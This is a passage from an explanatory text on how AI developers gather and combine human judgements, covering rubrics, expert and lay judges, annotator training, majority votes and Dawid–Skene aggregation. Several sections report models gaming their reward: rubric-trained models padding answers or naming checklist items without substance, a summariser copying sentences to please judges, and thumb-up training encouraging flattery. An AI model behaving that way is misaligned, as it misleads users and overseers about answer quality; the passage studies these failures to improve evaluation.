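This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over guessing. The remaining share is very uncertain (95% interval 6% to 57%). Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer memo can cover more. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers. But the two texts in a pair typically differed by about 600 words, and the median comparison took less time than the two-plus minutes needed to read that many words. Many of the lawyers must have skimmed, even allowing for texts they had already seen in an earlier pair.

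In this study, comparisons therefore recovered the intended order better than these particular rubrics did, but recovering that order is not quite the same as recognising better legal work. Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience agreed with the intended order in only 55.7% of comparisons, against about 74% for those with seven years or fewer. The senior lawyers may have judged worse, or they may have been less impressed by what a model produces when prompted for excellent work.

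### Turning a profession's standards into a rubric

AI companies still have good reasons to want rubrics. Once an expert has written one, an AI judge can apply it to any number of answers and show which requirements each answer missed. This detail matters when a task has many requirements. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently, will meet all 20 on only 36% of tasks. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which uses expert rubrics for training, the strongest model passed 40.4% of the tasks on one test, and pass-or-fail grades alone would not have shown how close it came on the rest.

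Josh Dzieza's reporting for The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes the people who write rubrics. No checker existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work is. At Mercor, a company that sells training data, workers invent a request, write an ideal answer and list in detail what makes an answer ideal, which takes several hours. Other workers grade the rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam. Rubric writers have to put into words what they normally do by feel. One job advertisement sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain it clearly and logically.

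To turn a rubric into a training signal, developers give each criterion a weight, positive for something an answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (total size of all weights)

A rubric for advice on a legal claim might give 5 points for stating the deadline, 3 for naming the right court and 4 for not citing any invented cases. An answer that states the deadline and the court but invents a case scores 8/12, or 67%. An answer that gives only the deadline and invents nothing scores 9/12, or 75%. If the expert forgets to include the criterion about invented cases, the scores become 100% and 63%, so the answer with the invented case ranks higher.

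Rubrics often have this gap. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, while 8.6% penalised faults. Those rubrics were machine-made, but the split was still 76.1% to 22.5% in HealthBench, which physicians wrote. Even an expert who can list the facts an answer should contain can't list every way it could mislead.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. No doctor judged the answers overall, so the experiment shows only that judgments made with the rubric conflicted with the AI judges' general impressions, which may also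 be flawed.

The effect of training on rubrics also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), it lowered the appropriateness of answers by 28.9 points in medicine and raised it by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score about a third as much as adding real substance did, but in writing it had no detectable benefit. AI judges can make matters worse by giving marks for content that isn't there, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit".

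Testing a rubric before training on it is a sensible precaution. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) derives weighted criteria from experts' grading, then checks that the criteria reproduce the experts' ranking. Harvey's rubrics would probably have failed such a check against the lawyers' comparisons.

### Marking errors, editing and watching users

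Error marking is common in the evaluation of translations, where a judge can point to the wrong word. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) improved one such method with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and colour-coded scales with distinct steps. Judges then agreed more with one another and with their own earlier answers, even though they had more experience with the old version. They also worked faster when they saw translations side by side, and showing three at a time best balanced speed and consistency. Error marking can still miss that a translation is dull to read.

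A judge who edits a reply both marks what is wrong with it and supplies a correction. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025), people held conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and corrected its replies as they went. In-house staff took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation on average, and outside contractors took 30 to 45. The researchers wanted questions the chatbot would get wrong, so their software warned anyone who had made few edits. Such a warning could also encourage people to change sentences that were fine.

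Asking judges for a reason with each comparison is a cheaper way to find out what was wrong, but the length allowed affects what they write. Judges for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) were limited to one or two sentences and wrote 215 characters on average. Judges for its predecessor, who had no such limit, averaged 483 characters and more often mentioned each quality the researchers looked for.

Clicks and thumbs-up come from people with real needs, but they are hard to interpret. A cook who closes the chat after reading "180°C" may be satisfied or may have given up. A thumbs-up is a deliberate opinion, but many users never give one, and those who do usually give it before the cake has baked, when they don't yet know whether the advice worked. A model trained to get thumbs-up may also learn to please people instead of informing them.

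### Instructions define the target

A judge asked "Which is more accurate?" about the two oven answers should pick 176.67°C, the correct conversion to two decimal places. A judge asked "Which is more helpful?" should pick 180°C, because no oven dial has a mark for 176.67 and the cook may have a fan oven. Changing one word reverses the label, even though neither judge has made a mistake, and determines whether a model trained on the labels will learn to give decimals or to round. If the question is only "Which is better?", some judges will choose each answer, and the developer may mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

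Christiano and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for Enduro that should lead judges to opposite choices. A clip in which the agent overtakes three cars should win when judges are told to favour passing "as many cars as you can", and lose when they are told to favour staying level with other cars. Christiano and colleagues also settled trade-offs that judges would otherwise have settled themselves. Judges were to prefer a robot arm that stayed at a middling distance from its target throughout the clip to one that was close for half of it and far away for the rest. If a player's character was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat it as average play.

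Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Researchers worded it to favour either the reward collected during a clip or how close the behaviour came to the best available, and people's preferences shifted slightly in the intended direction.

More detailed definitions don't always produce better labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using definitions designed to make judges agree. The judges did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that classification, although the study was supposed to reflect viewers' opinions. Kraus and Kroll advise relying on people's ordinary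 understanding of such concepts. That is right when the goal is to measure public opinion, but a company enforcing its own policy on violence needs to tell judges exactly what the policy covers.

### Pilot rounds and feedback

A pilot round, in which a few judges label a small sample, is the easiest way to find a bad question. Kraus and Kroll recommend checking whether each disagreement comes from a slip or an unclear instruction, which need fixing, or from a genuine difference of opinion, which does not.

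Rosenthal and colleagues found in a pilot that people were asking the chatbot questions it could already answer. Staff needed to correct about 41% of its replies and contractors about 28%. The researchers then sent both groups examples of harder questions and added hints and a checklist to the software. In the main round, staff corrected about 92% of replies and contractors about 71%. The contractors' figure excludes 309 of their 800 conversations, which their agency had rejected. Staff could question the researchers directly, while contractors had to go through an intermediary. Direct contact probably helped, but the staff were also more experienced, and they were paid by the hour while contractors were paid per accepted conversation.

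Judges' standards can also shift as they work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this. Feedback from these checks suits judges who are applying the developer's standard, but not judges whose own preferences the developer wants to learn.

### "Equal" and "can't tell"

In Christiano and colleagues' pendulum-balancing task, two fallen pendulums counted as a "tie", and a pendulum off the edge of the screen often counted as a "can't tell". Ties were used to train the reward model to predict that each clip had an even chance of being preferred, while "can't tell" answers were not used to train it.

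Yang and colleagues allowed neither. They told the lawyers to follow any slight preference, "even if it feels like a coin toss", to get the most from every vote. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* provides some support for this. Some experts in that study never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared ties more often agreed less with the group.

But a forced answer can look like an opinion when the judge has none. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. The researchers found that removing the most inconsistent judges from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

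Leaving out an "equal" option does little damage if several people judge each pair, because random choices between equally good answers tend to cancel. Leaving out "can't tell" is riskier. A judge who doesn't understand two legal memos but has to choose one may well pick the longer, and if other judges do the same, their errors won't cancel.

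## Choosing between experts and non-experts

When a developer wants to compare two legal memos, the right person to ask depends on the question. A lawyer can say whether a memo states the law correctly. Someone who has practised applying a rubric should judge whether the memo meets its criteria, whether or not they have a law degree. Only clients can say whether they understand the memo, because a lawyer would have to guess.

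People use "expertise" to mean knowledge of the subject, training in the labelling task, or standing, which means being one of the people whose preference counts. A judge can have any one of these without the others. A non-expert is a judge who lacks specialist knowledge of the subject, even if the developer has trained them thoroughly for the task.

Even in law, whose judgment is sought can matter more than how much they know, because courts often ask what a reasonable person would have thought. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an earlier study that asked ordinary people and legal professionals from elite law schools the same questions, and it describes the professionals' perspective as sceptical and shaped by legal doctrine. A developer who wanted the ordinary view but asked only professionals would get a misleading answer, even though they are experts.

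### What an untrained crowd can do

The best-known evidence for using non-experts comes from *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, labelled each item in five language tasks. The researchers compared the pooled answers with existing labels, mostly from experts.

| Task | Ten non-experts, pooled | For comparison |
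|---|---|---|
| Rate six emotions in a headline | Correlation of 0.67 with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.952 with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% |
| Say which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for this version of the task |
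| Pick the right sense of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

On the headlines, one non-expert was a poorer judge than one expert, but the average of four non-experts matched an expert overall. Among individual emotions, anger, disgust and sadness needed only two non-experts, joy seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten fell slightly short (0.689, against 0.711 for one expert).

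"Matched an expert" here means that the non-experts agreed with the other experts as closely as an expert did. A test like this can't normally show a crowd outperforming the experts, because it treats the experts' labels as correct. It did so once, on a sentence beginning "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", where the crowd's answer was counted as its only error on the word "president". The official label defined the word as the head of a company, and nine of the ten non-experts correctly disagreed.

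Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the headline ratings. On five of seven scales, a program trained on one non-expert label per headline did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. They suggest this is because each set of non-expert labels came from several people, so no one person's biases dominated. All the programs predicted poorly, however, with average correlations of only 0.14 for non-expert labels and 0.12 for expert labels.

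The researchers chose five tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural, and all five depend on knowledge that most fluent readers of English have. A developer can't use the results to judge whether ten non-experts could spot a wrong drug dose, because asking more people doesn't help if none of them knows the right dose.

### Training judges to mean the same thing

Judges can know enough to answer a question and still understand it differently from the developer. The judges in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) liked summaries that the OpenAI researchers thought fairly poor. OpenAI had hired them through the labelling company Scale AI and given them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they made the same choice as a researcher 46% of the time, while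 two researchers made the same choice about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

Ziegler and colleagues told judges to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Copying a sentence from the post is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some judges looked for copied text as a quick check. The model learned to copy whole sentences, and the judges preferred its summaries to those written by people. The researchers called it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of people who had trained it.

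Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, changed how they worked with judges the following year. They answered judges' questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and measured their agreement with researchers throughout the project. They also sent judges large batches to label and retrained the model between batches, instead of collecting labels continuously while the model trained.

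These judges agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, give or take 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%, give or take 4. The gap is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the judges understood the task better than the researchers did. Nor can anyone set 77% directly against the 46% of 2019, because it is easier to match someone by luck when there are two options than when there are four. A rough correction measures how far agreement got from guessing (0) towards perfection (1):

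corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this measure, agreement between judges and researchers rose from 0.28 in the first project to 0.54 in the second, while agreement between researchers barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.46. The rise therefore probably came from the way the researchers trained and monitored the judges, although the two projects also used different summaries. It is harder to credit the judges for the better summaries of 2020, because the largest model that year was also more than eight times the size of the earlier one.

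The coaching taught judges what Stiennon and colleagues meant by a good summary. This was the right thing to teach because the researchers had defined the goal as summaries that were good "according to our judgments". But the 77% figure measures only how well the judges learned that standard, so if the researchers' taste in summaries was poor, well-trained judges would have reproduced it.

Training also works better on some mistakes than on others. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, studied professional annotators who looked for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling, in internet memes. Each week an expert in argumentation rechecked 100 memes and discussed the mistakes with the annotators, who made significantly fewer errors in the following weeks than in the first. When annotators began misusing a label, the problem usually faded quickly after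 a meeting. But the most common error, accounting for 1,102 of 2,001, was missing a technique, and feedback did much less to reduce it, since explaining what a label like "loaded language" means can't make a tired annotator notice every case.

The annotators' agreement with one another was also a poor guide to their agreement with the expert, so a developer who tracked only agreement among annotators would have learned little about whether the labels were correct. A single expert decided which labels were correct, and nobody else checked those decisions.

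### When the question needs knowledge

Coaching on the task can't give judges a language they don't read well. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested how much this matters, using news translations from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition. They had 1,418 passages translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair they compared ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines. Crowd workers scored the passages from 0 to 6, and six professional translators per language pair used the same scale. These are some of the average scores, with each translation's rank out of ten:

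| | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | |
| Human translation B | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| Human translation, reworded | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| Tohoku (machine) | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| **Chinese to English** | | |
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

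The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. The crowd ranked a machine translation first for Chinese to English, but its top eight scores were within 0.12 points of one another, so their order means very little. The crowd differed from the professionals mostly because it couldn't tell the translations apart, not because it held a different opinion of them. Each passage had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd, but this can't explain much of the difference, because averaging over more than a thousand passages removes most random error.

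The reworded German translation is a different case. Linguists had paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could, and crowd workers ranked the result below two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the workers share this error, and adding more of them would only have repeated it.

Another six professionals per language pair marked individual errors, which counted 5 points if major and usually 1 if minor. They too put all the human translations first. In German, the best human translation averaged 0.75 error points per passage, while the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Most of the automatic metrics in the competition agreed with this ranking more closely than the competition's own human scores did.

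The abstract by Freitag and colleagues attributes those official scores to crowd workers, but this is true only of Chinese to English. The official judges for English to German were a mix of researchers and translators, and they ranked the reworded translation last of ten. Some knowledge of translation evidently didn't keep them from misjudging it, so the way the competition collected its scores may be partly to blame.

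*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowds to judge translations used older, weaker translation programs. Anyone can reject a garbled sentence, but it takes someone who reads both languages well to notice a fluent sentence that says something slightly different from the original. Developers therefore need to retest their judges as their models improve, since the errors that remain are the ones non-experts find hardest to see.

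### Readers, patients and clients

In fiction there is no original to check against, and it is less obvious whose opinion should count. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading creative-writing programmes write short passages in the style of well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were by AI. No writer judged their own passages.

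When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% (both figures follow from the odds ratios in the paper). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how well AI writes today, but the first comparison shows the two groups reaching opposite verdicts on the same texts.

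The trained writers' earlier verdict was probably about the prose rather than a bias towards their colleagues' style, since they came to favour the AI passages once the extra training had removed clichés and other signs of machine writing. They also agreed with one another moderately well about the first set of passages (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41), while general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). The general readers may have been careless, or they may just have different tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected.

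The two groups may also have been looking for different things. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) grouped readers by the features that influenced their ratings. One group, mostly lay readers, valued readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of the theme and expressive style. Neither group is wrong, so a developer has to decide whom the stories are for. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay judges alongside 28 expert writers because the experts were not always representative of the people who buy books.

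The accuracy of a medical answer isn't a matter of taste. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to questions a patient might ask. The laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably and about equally. ChatGPT's answers tended to be harder for laypeople to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. With so few judges, either pattern could be due to chance. A developer would still want physicians to judge accuracy and patients to judge clarity, and shouldn't treat patients' trust as evidence of accuracy.

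Legal advice carries the same risk. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users who had asked AI for help with real legal problems. Some acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Only a minority checked it by asking several models. A thumbs-up from someone who trusted the advice because of how it sounded probably reflects that reassurance, and is very weak evidence that the advice was right.

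### Experts disagree too

Experts often disagree about the same item, even after careful training. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed ratings of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. The 63 raters had backgrounds in mathematics, had passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards aligned. Yet the correlation between two raters' scores for the same lesson was only 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 aspects of teaching. For the quality of the teacher's explanations, it was 0.27.

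Hardy estimates that lasting differences between teachers accounted for only about 11% of the variation in ratings, with the rest coming from the lesson, the rater and chance. American schools use ratings like these to make serious decisions about teachers. Hardy also estimates that the average rating would become stable if enough experts rated the same lesson. But a stable average can still be wrong, and Hardy found racial bias in the human ratings.

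Low agreement isn't always worrying. For *ANVIL* (2026), expert teachers rated AI-made analogies and animations on a four-point scale and gave identical scores less than half the time. Their chance-corrected agreement was at most 0.15. But most disagreements were between a 3 and a 4, and when nearly everything is good, judges have few differences in quality to agree on. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), pairs of counselling experts gave the same score to 47% of sessions but were within one point of each other on 97%. A single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, and averaging four experts' ratings raised it to 0.82.

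Experts also differ in skill. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a study of 1,324 trained evaluators who each rated four lesson videos. They were accurate as a group, but their individual accuracy varied considerably. A qualification or training course therefore does not replace testing each evaluator.

### Testing judges with known answers

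The usual test is to include some questions whose answers the developer already knows. Developers can use the results to reject weak judges or to give them less weight. Snow and colleagues describe a simple weighting for yes-or-no questions, where a is the share of known questions the judge got right:

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets 0. One 90% judge therefore outweighs five 60% judges. A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a "yes" from them counts towards "no". Snow and colleagues used a fuller version that also allows for judges who say "yes" too readily. Compared with a simple majority vote, it raised accuracy by 4.0 points in judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4 points in judging the order of events.

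A test needs enough questions to separate skill from luck. On a test of 10 yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 8, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a judge who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of failing. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, those chances fall to less than 1% and about 4%.

The known answers also have to be beyond reasonable dispute. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI system's scores for teaching videos, including some deliberately wrong ones, to see whether the experts would notice. It left out cases where expert opinion was unclear or where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test fair but easier than the job, because a judge who gets the clear cases right can still fail on the difficult ones, which are often the reason for hiring an expert.

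When the judge's own preference is the ground truth, a developer can't test the judge against known answers and can only check whether they are paying attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting comparisons from a chatbot's own users, who often know their field better than a hired judge but vary in how much care they take. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and keeps only the labels of attentive users. Attentive users with unusual tastes may look inattentive and have their labels discarded.

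### Sending each question to the right judge

A single pass mark treats a judge as equally good at everything, though a tax lawyer may be excellent on one memo and no better than a layperson on the next. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much a developer could gain by choosing a judge for each question. They took the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for a judge's choice and added a reliability, β, which depends on the judge and on the pair of clips being compared:

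P(judge prefers A to B) = exp(β × R_A) / (exp(β × R_A) + exp(β × R_B))

R_A and R_B are the true rewards of the two clips. If R_A is one point higher than R_B, a judge with β = 3 picks clip A 95% of the time, and a judge with β = 0.1 picks it 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

In one experiment, agents learned two movement tasks from four simulated judges, each reliable in a different region of the task. A simulated walker scored 259 on average when the program picked judges at random and 890 when it always picked the judge with the highest β. On the pole-balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, although results there varied widely between the five runs.

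Some pairs fell outside every judge's region because the two clips were too different. Pairing similar clips raised the walker's score to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips provides less information. Combining similar pairs with pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed gave scores of 939 for the walker and 794 for pole balancing.

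The program knew every β in advance, so these results show the gain from perfect knowledge of the judges. With real people, a developer has to estimate β, for instance by scoring each judge on questions with known answers, separately for each subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman expect this to be hard, but they see promise in looking at how a judge's answers to similar questions vary.

A simpler form of routing divides the question instead of the items. For a chatbot's answer about a medicine, a pharmacist can check the dose, a trained non-expert can check that the answer includes the required warnings, and patients can say whether they understood it. The pharmacist then spends no time on the last two questions, which the others can answer at least as well.

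### Do researchers say who their judges were?

Readers can't tell whether judges were suited to a question unless researchers describe the judges. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. An AI model extracted the details from the papers, and on a small hand-checked sample it matched the agreed answers about as often as two people matched each other.

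| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited the judges | 90.4% |
| The judges' expertise | 86.5% |
| The guidelines they followed | 34.1% |
| Their proficiency in the language | 24.0% |
| Their training for the task | 18.7% |

Most papers report something about what the judges knew, but fewer than one in five report how the researchers trained them. Without that information, a reader usually couldn't tell whether a project was run like OpenAI's in 2019 or like its successor. The share of papers that report the judges' language proficiency is also low for a field that works on language, given how badly crowd workers judged translations from Chinese.

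The true reporting rates are probably somewhat lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract, and such papers are likely to describe it more fully. The people who read the papers for the study also often disagreed about what a paper had said on expertise. Some researchers may have trained their judges without reporting it. Reporting was already improving before a major group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022, and the checklist produced no clear jump in reporting. Papers that used judges to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset, even though a claim that one model is better than another often depends entirely on who the judges were.

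## Combining judgements and reading disagreement

When several judges answer the same question, developers have to decide how to use their answers to train or test a model. They usually take the majority's answer. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes or different ones, and on whether the minority is mistaken at all.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so

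P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 72% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 81% of the time. When each judge is right with probability p, the majority's gain in accuracy over a single judge is p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Voting therefore improves accuracy when p is above one half and reduces it when p is below.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries that enough judges had labelled. A single judge agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three judges agreed with them 77% of the time. This gain of five points is smaller than the nine points the formula seems to predict.

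The 81% figure treats the researchers as always right, and they agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability q, then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q = 0.839, or about 84%. A judge and a researcher also agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a judge's true accuracy, a, satisfies

0.839a + 0.161(1 − a) = 0.72

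and a comes to 0.824. Three such judges reach the right majority 91.8% of the time, and that majority agrees with a researcher 0.839 × 0.918 + 0.161 × 0.082 = 78% of the time. The observed 77% is very close. On this reckoning the judges were better than 72% suggests, and even a panel that never made a mistake would have agreed with a researcher only 84% of the time.

The judges' agreement with one another provides a partial check on this. They agreed 72% of the time, and putting that into the first equation gives them an accuracy of 83%, almost the same as the 82% from the other method.

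The calculation assumes that every comparison has one right answer, that all comparisons are equally hard, and that all judges are equally good and make their mistakes independently. It also mixes figures from different subsets. The researchers' 73% comes from comparisons between summaries by one of the smaller models, while the 72% and 77% come from part of the training data. The 73% has a standard error of four points, but this matters little, since any value from 69% to 77% leads to a prediction between 77% and 79%. A bigger worry is that shared mistakes among the judges would also have limited the gain from voting, and we can't tell from these figures whether those mistakes or the researchers' own explain the result.

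### When judges make the same mistake

In a hypothetical comparison of legal memos, each judge is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the pairs. In the remaining fifth, the worse memo is longer and sounds more confident, and each judge is right only 30% of the time.

| Judges voting | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 30.0% | 74.0% |
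| 3 | 93.9% | 21.6% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 16.3% | 81.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 12.6% | 81.6% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.7% | 80.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at seven judges and then falls back towards 80%. Beyond seven, extra judges barely improve accuracy on the ordinary pairs, and each one makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the misleading pairs.

The problem is hard to detect from the votes alone, because a large panel splits about 70 to 30 in favour of the worse memo on a misleading pair, which looks like a comfortable majority. To find it, the developer needs a reference judgement on a sample of pairs from someone who won't be misled by length. The crowd workers who seemed to prefer literal translations in Freitag and colleagues' study may have had a similar weakness, which a larger crowd would have shared.

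### Estimating each judge's error rates

A majority vote counts a careless judge as much as a careful one. Developers who have questions with known answers can use them to weight the judges, as Snow and colleagues did. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that needs no known answers. It works out the answers and the judges' reliability together, by going back and forth between them:

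1. Estimate the answers. For each item, take the share of judges who chose an answer as the probability that it is correct.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if those probabilities were right. Suppose the judges are sorting emails, and the probabilities of being spam add up to 40 across all the emails. If the emails that judge A called spam account for 36 of the 40, judge A catches 90% of spam. The same sum for legitimate emails gives judge A's rate of false alarms.
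3. Estimate the answers again, this time taking each judge's error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives the formula for step 3. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) multiplies the overall frequency of an answer by the probability that each judge would give the label they gave if that answer were correct. Say that half of all emails are spam. Judge A catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate emails, while judges B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 40%. Judge A calls an email spam and the other two disagree:

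spam: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072

legitimate: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability of spam is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, so judge A outweighs the other two.

Dawid and Skene's method keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, which helps when judges err in a particular direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated judges, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The lead was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when no judge was adversarial, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when judges missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. These results are about the best that can be expected from the method, because the simulated judges voted independently, as it assumes.

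Real judges often make the same mistakes. If most of them prefer the worse of two legal memos because it is longer, step 1 marks it as probably better. Step 2 then gives a poor record to the few judges who chose the better memo, and step 3 gives their judgements less weight. Repeating the steps reinforces the mistake. A single expert among nine laypeople could end up with the lowest weight on the panel.

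Dependence between judges also makes the method overconfident. Suppose ten judges, each right 70% of the time, split eight to two. If they are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the eight are (0.7/0.3)⁶, or 161 to 1, a confidence of 99.4%. If several of the eight share a habit, the true odds are much lower. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, measured the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on 39 human-labelled datasets. The gap averaged 13.6 points for Dawid–Skene, which tended to be overconfident. It averaged 12.0 points for majority vote, with eight votes out of ten read as 80% confidence, and majority vote tended to be underconfident. GLAD, a later method that also estimates each item's difficulty, did no better than Dawid–Skene.

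Singer and colleagues corrected much of this using a set of known answers. Rescaling the confidences to fit those answers cut the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene, but only to 10.6 for the majority vote. A developer who wants to act on the probabilities, for instance by sending every item below 90% to an expert, therefore still needs some known answers.

Known answers are also essential when there are only two judges. On a yes-or-no question, two judges can give four combinations of answers, and the frequencies of these provide only three independent numbers. The method has five unknowns, two error rates for each judge and the overall frequency of "yes", so many solutions fit the data equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two AI classifiers, used 400 human labels to set the starting values, and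 assumed that each classifier is usually right. Some assumption of that kind is necessary with any number of judges, because a solution that reverses every inferred answer and treats every good judge as a bad one fits the data just as well.

Finally, Dawid–Skene is designed for categories. If judges rate essays from 1 to 5, it treats the ratings as five separate classes, even though essay quality varies by degrees. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges, shows that in this case Dawid–Skene may never beat a plain average of the ratings, however many items there are.

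### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many projects have no reference judgements, and report how often their judges agree instead. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Here two judges have each checked the same 200 comments for threats:

| | B flags it | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| A passes it | 15 | 165 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

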